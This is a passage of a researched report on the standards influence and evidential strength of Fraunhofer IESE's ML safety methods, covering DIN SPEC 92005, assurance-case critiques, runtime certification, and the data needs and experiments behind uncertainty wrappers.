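Other groups have started to refer to DIN SPEC 92005. It is one of ten references that DIN lists for DIN SPEC 92006, which sets requirements for tools that test AI. The project plan for DIN SPEC 92007 lists both documents as related work (DIN, 2025). The DIN SPEC 92007 consortium included three other Fraunhofer institutes but not Fraunhofer IESE, so people outside the original group evidently consider DIN SPEC 92005 relevant. However, DIN SPEC 92005 is about uncertainty in general, so a reference to it is not an endorsement of the wrapper.

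### A possible international successor

DIN SPEC 92005 may matter most as the basis for an international specification. IABG describes it as the foundation for ISO/IEC TS 25223, a project IABG expects to lead until early 2028. The proposal for that project, which the British standards body BSI published for comment, covers the same matters in the same order as DIN SPEC 92005: terms, aspects of uncertainty, applications, approaches and requirements, followed by explanatory annexes and example use cases. The proposal widens the subject from machine learning to AI systems in general, and mentions neither the German document nor wrappers.

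A technical specification (TS) would have more authority than a DIN SPEC. KAN counts technical specifications among the documents that must follow the full international rules, and recommends them when safety requirements are needed quickly. DIN assigns the project to a joint ISO and IEC working group on functional safety and AI, which is also well placed to influence safety practice.

Fraunhofer IESE still has a role in standards work. Its *UncertAInty* describes a 30-month project, funded by the German economics ministry, in which partners from industry, research and standardisation work on uncertainty in AI as part of developing TS 25223. The project gives the institute time and public money to argue for its approach.

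It is not yet clear whether the wrapper will appear in the final version of ISO/IEC's *Guidance and requirements for uncertainty quantification in AI systems*. The committee registered the project in August 2024, and its official stage had not changed by May 2026. The committee could keep the traffic-sign example, replace it, or drop it to save space. If it keeps the example, the wrapper will be included in an international document under stricter rules than those for a DIN SPEC.

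### Standards with a weaker connection

VDE-AR-E 2842-61 is a German application rule for developing trustworthy autonomous systems. VDE, the country's electrical engineering association, publishes it in several parts. The fifth part, *Development and trustworthiness of autonomous/cognitive systems* (2025), covers development at the level of individual technologies. Its current edition dates from July 2025.

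Some of the thinking behind the rule resembles Fraunhofer IESE's. In the fortiss interview *Artificial intelligence*, Henrik Putzer distinguishes random hardware failures, systematic software faults and a further type of AI failure that is "related to uncertainty". He also calls for structured safety arguments like those in an assurance case. But these ideas are not unique to Fraunhofer IESE. Putzer notes, for instance, that the US Food and Drug Administration already expects such arguments for medical products containing AI.

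Putzer worked on the rule at fortiss, Bavaria's research institute for software-intensive systems, which led the development and contributed to the content. Fraunhofer IESE's connection to the rule is much weaker. The institute's biography of Kläs mentions standards work with DIN and VDE, but not this rule or any contribution to it. Even if Kläs or a colleague took part, that alone would not show that any of the four methods had shaped the text.

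Three international publications matter more for manufacturers:

- **ISO/IEC TR 5469** is a technical report on functional safety and AI, published in 2024. It describes risks and available methods but sets no requirements. India adopted the text unchanged that year, in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), and the German edition, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), followed.
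- **ISO/IEC TS 22440** will add requirements. Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, contains examples of application. It was a committee draft in spring 2026, when the comment period closed on 11 April. A German edition of the first part, which holds the requirements, has been in preparation since 2025.
- **ISO/PAS 8800** covers AI in road vehicles. The final vote on ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) ended in October of that year. Work on a follow-up report, DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, began in June 2026.

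The documents' subject matter overlaps with the institute's research. TR 5469, for example, covers the use of conventional safety functions to keep an AI-controlled system safe, and a ConSert monitor could be part of such a function. But the published summary of TR 5469 and DIN's summary of the first part of TS 22440 mention none of the four methods. This is only weak evidence against influence, since a summary of a few sentences would seldom mention particular methods. The examples in the third part of TS 22440 are a likely place to find one of the methods, because the wrapper was included in DIN SPEC 92005 as an example. Without a passage that uses or cites one of them, the claim that Fraunhofer IESE shaped these documents is unproven.

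Siemens, which led the rail project safe.trAIn, planned to use its extension of CFTs there, but neither of the two specifications that the partners announced in VDE's *Putting safe AI on the rails* (2025) is about fault trees. DIN DKE SPEC 99002 defines terms for AI in railways, and DIN DKE SPEC 99004 explains how to specify the conditions under which an automated train may operate. The second is somewhat relevant to wrappers, which need a clear definition of a model's intended scope, but any automated train needs such a definition too. The consortium included two Fraunhofer institutes, IAIS and IKS, but not Fraunhofer IESE.

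### Other researchers' use of the methods

Citation counts can be a very misleading measure of influence for methods like these. *Engineering conditional safety certificates for open adaptive systems* (2013), a Fraunhofer IESE paper, describes how to derive ConSerts from established safety engineering and reports a feasibility study in agriculture, carried out in an industry project. It has only two citations in Scopus, a large index of academic publications. However, the paper followed earlier work that introduced ConSerts. Researchers crediting the idea would more naturally cite the original publications or the 2014 thesis, so the 2013 paper's count is weak evidence of the method's overall influence.

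A high citation count could be just as misleading. Fraunhofer IESE lists twelve selected publications on managing uncertainty in AI from 2018 to 2023, and Kläs is an author of all of them. If the nine that came after the 2019 paper introducing the wrapper all cited it, that paper would have nine citations from Kläs's own collaborations alone. Some of his co-authors work for companies or other institutes, so even a count that excluded Fraunhofer IESE's staff could include partners who had helped develop the method.

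A passing mention also adds as much to a citation count as a paper that rebuilds a method, and engineers who use a method without publishing are not counted. Looking at what other researchers have built is more informative.

CFTs do best by this measure. Marc Zeller and Francesco Montrone of Siemens combined them with Markov chains, which model how a system moves from one state to another. This addresses a gap, because an ordinary fault tree shows which failures combine to cause an accident but not their order or any repair in between. Zeller later extended CFTs to machine learning, which also changed what the trees can express. These are substantial developments, but Siemens has worked with Fraunhofer IESE for years and is more a partner than an outsider. The CFT software from the Technical University of Munich is more independent, and suggests that its developers expected engineers outside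 the original group to want the method.

It is difficult to separate outside interest in DDIs from the inventors' own work. When the DEIS partners cite or extend one another's work, this doesn't show outside interest, because they developed the method.

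## Can the methods justify a claim that machine learning is safe?

None of the four methods can show by itself that a machine-learning system is safe, and Fraunhofer IESE does not claim that they can. The institute proposes building an assurance case and using the other methods to supply evidence for it. This approach can support a modest claim, for example that a model misses fewer than 1 in 500 stop signs on German roads. It can't yet show that a system meets the failure rates that standards set for the most critical functions, mainly because nobody has enough suitable test data.

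### The institute's proposal

Adler and Klaes (also spelled Kläs) argue for the approach in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022). The paper came out of ExamAI, a German project on testing and auditing AI, and focuses on factory machinery. Machinery safety standards list the measures for each safety integrity level (SIL) in tables, which assume that people programmed the software explicitly.

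Adler and Klaes give two reasons why it would be difficult to write similar tables for machine learning. First, the existing standards do not state how effective their software measures are, so nobody can check whether a new measure for machine learning is equally good. Second, learned models for common classification tasks are wrong in 10⁻¹ to 10⁻³ of cases, while a SIL 4 function that acts on demand, such as an emergency stop, may fail in only 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ of demands. The models' error rate is therefore 10 to 10,000 times the allowed failure rate.

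SIL 4 is the hardest possible comparison. Each level down allows ten times as many failures, so a good classifier could already meet the failure limit for SIL 1 or SIL 2. But these limits apply only to hardware faults, so meeting one would not make a learned model compliant.

Adler and Klaes propose an argument for each manufacturer to adapt to its own system. The manufacturer first shows that it has avoided learned models wherever conventional software would do, and that it has limited the harm the remaining models can cause, for instance with plausibility checks. It then argues that each remaining model's failure probability is as low as reasonably practicable and below a set target. The target alone would be too lenient for, say, a warning signal where there was none before, because even a poor warning might meet it.

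Writing the argument down should also expose hidden assumptions. For example, if an infrared camera detects workers, the argument depends on whether their body heat is visible through their clothes, so the manufacturer may have to restrict what they wear.

The researchers presented this proposal at a workshop with experts from industry, Germany's statutory accident insurers, and bodies for work safety and standardisation. Adler and Klaes report the discussion by topic without saying who held which view, so it is hard to tell how many of the experts were persuaded. One problem discussed was that two auditors might judge the same assurance case differently, since no objective criteria exist for accepting one. Another was that suppliers can protect trade secrets by hiding the details of their part of the argument, but then other companies cannot check those details for flaws. Very few people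 also know both safety engineering and data science well. A checklist requires less reasoning than an assurance case, so it can be faster and cheaper.

The project recommended setting up experimental spaces for trying the approach, supporting work on standards, and bringing the safety and AI communities closer together. These are reasons to develop assurance cases further, not to certify machines with them now.

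### Do assurance cases make systems safer?

The main critics of assurance cases address the general approach and have not examined Fraunhofer IESE's methods. Their objections also apply to Digital Dependability Identities (DDIs), because the core of a DDI is an assurance case.

Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT who had advised the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, examined safety cases as a basis for regulation in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) and opposed adopting them in the United States. The main worry is confirmation bias. People who have to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and their reviewers tend to do the same. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) goes further and reports research suggesting that it may be impossible to write a safety case free of this bias.

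Leveson also doubts that regulators could cope with safety cases. *NYTimes* (Leveson, 2014), a mailing-list post, compares offshore oil inspection in several countries. Norway had about 100 highly trained staff for 105 installations, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500. Leveson adds that civil aviation, which has one of the best safety records, relies on prescriptive rules instead, and that supporters of safety cases have not shown that their approach works better.

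Both sides cite the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that had missed the key dangers. According to the MIT Energy Initiative's *risk management in the oil and gas industry*, the review found that safety cases created a "culture of paper safety". But Haddon-Cave also concluded that a properly prepared safety case would have prevented the loss, so Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, treats the review as evidence that safety cases are crucial when engineers do them well. The accident shows that a bad safety case can pass review, but not whether a checklist would have caught the same dangers.

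Supporters reply that prescriptive rules also contain an argument. John Rushby, a computer scientist at the American research institute SRI, points out in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* that a standards committee in effect builds a generic safety case when it decides what evidence to require, but usually does not write that case down. This matters for machine learning because an unwritten argument may depend on assumptions that no longer hold. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* adds that the inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha oil platform disaster found prescription alone insufficient.

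The critics are largely right that evidence for safety cases is lacking. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, of the University of York, where much of the method originated, concede in *Safety Cases* that "the evidence base for the value of safety cases is poor". They reply that hardly any safety activity has better evidence, since accidents are rare and companies cannot develop the same system twice for comparison. Their former colleague Andrew Rae made a more damaging concession in reply to Leveson. He thought that safety cases should be at least as good as prescription if done properly, but he was not convinced that any industry, except possibly railways, consistently did them properly.

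A more recent paper by Hawkins suggests a partial remedy for confirmation bias, which is for engineers to stop after each step of the argument and look for reasons it might be wrong. The paper illustrates this on an insulin pump but does not test whether it finds more hazards. There is some encouraging evidence from practice. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 practitioners, 12 of whom had used such counter-arguments. One recalled that a team had found about 25 problems in a real product that its earlier safety cases had missed, about 12 of them hard to fix. This is one person's recollection, and the interviewers drew their sample from their own contacts.

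These findings are a reason to expect less from DDIs. A DDI can reveal that an argument relies on an outdated fault tree, but it cannot identify a hazard that nobody thought of. Hawkins argues that better practice matters more than new notations and tools. Habli and colleagues suggest that safety cases may work partly because writing them by hand makes engineers understand their system. If so, software that assembles the argument automatically could remove some of the benefit.

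Quantifying confidence in an assurance case doesn't solve the problem either. Some researchers assign a degree of confidence to each piece of evidence and use these values to calculate confidence in the top claim. Graydon and Holloway of NASA reviewed such techniques in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. They found that proponents usually offered an example with a plausible result instead of a controlled experiment. Diemert and colleagues report that when Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce the examples, they mostly failed or got implausible results. Of 19 practitioners interviewed, 13 had a negative opinion of these techniques, and only two had used one on a real system.

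This criticism mostly does not apply to the uncertainty wrapper, which estimates how often a model is wrong by counting errors, whereas the techniques Graydon and Holloway studied estimate how much to believe an argument. It does apply to the wrapper's estimate of scope risk, which relies on expert judgement.

### Can a certificate cover conditions that nobody foresaw?

Six years before Schneider's thesis on Conditional Safety Certificates (ConSerts), Rushby (2008) proposed in *Runtime Certification* that part of certification be carried out while a system is in operation. Developers were increasingly settling a system's final configuration only when they installed it or while it was running. Rushby wanted to base this certification on an assurance case, so any gaps in that case would carry over to the certification.

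This could go wrong in the platoon. Suppose the follower's brakes have overheated on a long descent and can deliver only 3 m/s² instead of the assumed 6. The gap should then grow from 24 to 66 metres, according to the formula for the safe distance. But the follower's certificate has no condition for the brakes, so the monitor still allows the short gap. An engineer can add a condition for brake temperature only after thinking of it.

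Adler and Klaes acknowledge this problem for autonomous machines in general. Their example is a mobile robot in an open work yard, whose evasive manoeuvre may be wrong for a kind of moving object that its designers never considered. They propose attaching a measurement to each important claim and continuing to check it after the sale. A truck maker could, for instance, record how hard its trucks brake and find that 6 m/s² is too optimistic, but by then some trucks will already have been driving too close together.

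An ordinary certificate has the same blind spot and involves no checks on the road, so the objection is a poor argument for certifying only at the factory. The objection better supports caution about how manufacturers use runtime checks, since the trucks drive closer together only because the monitor is there.

Aviation is a useful guide to what a regulator might require. The European aviation regulator, EASA, expects passenger air taxis to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion flight hours. Torens, Nagarajan and colleagues from the German Aerospace Center, the CISPA research centre and the air-taxi maker Volocopter studied monitors for air taxis in *Certification Aspects of Runtime Assurance for Urban Air Mobility*. In their design, a monitor compares the positions that other aircraft broadcast with readings from the taxi's own sensor. If they disagree, the monitor restricts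 which warnings and manoeuvres the collision-avoidance software may issue.

Such a monitor can let a developer build the complex software to a less demanding level, but Torens and colleagues explain that the monitor must then meet the highest level required of the whole function. This is a reasonable trade-off because a monitor is much easier to verify than a neural network. They also argue that inspectors could assess their automatically generated monitor code with ordinary reviews and tests. Their generator can produce Rust, as Fraunhofer IESE's does, so the same approach might work for ConSerts. They left for later work the certification of the logic that decides when to switch to a safe fallback.

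The aviation example does not show who is responsible for a final check between two companies' products. An air taxi has one applicant who answers to the regulator for the whole aircraft. In the platoon, the follower makes the final decision but relies on a guarantee from the leader's manufacturer. If that guarantee is a speed error of at most 2 km/h and the true error is larger, the technical design does not determine which manufacturer is liable. EASA had not endorsed the underlying approach either, and Adler and Klaes noted in 2022 that its machine learning guidance did not explicitly mention assurance cases.

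### How much data a wrapper needs

A wrapper's bound is valid only if the calibration cases are independent of one another and represent the conditions in which the model will operate. Even when both assumptions hold, low error rates need a great deal of data. Rearranging the formula for a leaf without errors gives the number of cases n needed to show, with 99 per cent confidence, that the error rate is at most u:

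n = ln(0.01) / ln(1 − u)

| Error rate to be shown | Faultless cases needed in each leaf |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 460 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 4,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 (upper limit for SIL 4) | about 46,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 (lower limit for SIL 4) | about 460,000 |

A tree with 20 leaves would need at least 920,000 cases to show an error rate of at most 1 in 10,000 in every leaf. If heavy rain at night makes up 1 per cent of driving, developers who sample ordinary traffic must collect about 4.6 million cases to get 46,000 in those conditions. A better model does not reduce these numbers, since they are already the minimum for a model that makes no mistakes.

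In the institute's own example, Kläs and colleagues set a more modest target of missing fewer than 0.2 per cent of stop signs, with 99.99 per cent confidence. A model tested on 100,000 images passes if it misses fewer than 149. To support a miss rate below 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence and number of images, it could not miss any.

The scope risk sets a further limit that testing cannot remove. In the stop-sign example this risk is 0.05 per cent, which alone is five times the upper limit for SIL 4. To lower the risk, a manufacturer would have to keep the car within scope more reliably, for example by switching the function off at the border.

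### Experiments on the wrapper

Fraunhofer IESE has tested how well its wrappers estimate uncertainty. The tests use the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of an error and the actual outcome (1 for an error, 0 for a correct output), so a lower score is better.

The study of hard boundaries between leaves used simulated streets, with weather drawn from ten years of German records. The pedestrian detector was wrong in about 28 per cent of cases, so the wrapper had plenty to detect. In Gerber and colleagues' example, one extra millimetre of distance raised the estimated uncertainty from 16 to 43 per cent. These are the results for the ordinary tree and two of the smoother alternatives:

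| Method | Brier score | Unreliability | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.122 | 0.0007 | 0.0000007 |
| Random forest (average of many trees) | 0.119 | 0.113 | 0.059 |
| Soft decision tree (gradual transitions) | 0.162 | 0.162 | 0.107 |

Unreliability is the part of the score that comes from estimates not matching the observed error rates, and overconfidence is the part of unreliability that comes from estimates that were too low. Based on these figures, Gerber and colleagues consider the forest less attractive for many uses, even though its total score is slightly better.

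The contrast may be partly an artefact. Unreliability compares each estimate with the error rate among cases that received the same estimate. A tree gives thousands of cases the same value, but a smooth method gives nearly every case its own, and the error rate in a group of one is always 0 or 100 per cent. The total score, on which the tree and the forest are almost equal, does not have this problem. The tree's low unreliability is still a good result, but the calibration and test data came from the same simulator, so the experiment could not show whether the bound would hold on a real street.

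*Ternary Decision Trees with Locally-Adaptive Uncertainty Zones* (Smits, 2026), from outside Fraunhofer IESE, addresses the same weakness of decision trees. Its method blends the two branches for cases close to a boundary and flags those cases as uncertain. This could make a wrapper's estimates change less abruptly, but Smits did not test it on a wrapper.

*Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) reports another experiment, which used several images of the same traffic sign as a car approaches it. Combining the successive outputs by vote cut the error rate from 7.89 to 5.57 per cent on average, and to 3.69 per cent by the tenth image. A wrapper that also used the level of agreement between outputs improved the Brier score from 0.066 to 0.036. For 65.9 per cent of cases, it could give an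 upper bound of 0.72 per cent on the probability of error, at 99.9 per cent confidence.

The study also found that simply multiplying the uncertainties of several images gave badly overconfident results. Multiplying treats the errors as independent, so two images that each have a 10 per cent chance of error give a combined chance of 1 per cent. But dirt on the lens or a dark road spoils every image in a series. Ignoring the power supply shared by two radars is the same mistake.

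A similar problem may affect the 0.72 per cent bound. The calibration data came from only 392 series of images, which the researchers copied 28 times with different artificial weather and other defects. If only the 392 series count as independent, the bound would be about 1.7 per cent even with no errors. The true figure probably lies between the two, since changing the weather adds some variety. Groß and colleagues also kept all the data within the intended scope and left out the scope calculation, so 0.72 per cent is not the total uncertainty.

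Conformal prediction, the best-known alternative, also depends on representative data. It gives a set of answers, such as "60 or 80 km/h", that contains the right one at a guaranteed rate, rather than one answer with an error probability. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* that the classic guarantee is only an average. A method could be right 99 per cent of the time in dry weather and 79 per cent in rain, and still reach 95 per cent overall if it rains a fifth of the time. A wrapper that puts rain in a separate leaf avoids this problem, although the figure for each leaf is still an average over its cases. According to *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), conformal prediction may also lose its guarantee when conditions change after calibration.

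*Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods. The wrapper gave the most reliable error probabilities for single answers, a task for which conformal prediction was not designed. For sets of answers, a combination of both methods adapted best to different situations. All four researchers worked at Fraunhofer IESE, as did the teams behind the other two experiments. No outside group appears to have replicated any of the three experiments.

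The institute's best answer to the shortage of data is that the model does not have to meet the target alone. Kläs and colleagues count a missed stop sign as a safety failure of the component only if the wrapper gives no warning. Even then, other sensors may catch the error before anyone is hurt. With a bound of 0.72 per cent, the rest of the car would have to catch about 98.6 per cent of the remaining errors to reach 1 in 10,000. That may be achievable, but only if conditions such as fog do not make the other sensors fail at the same time.
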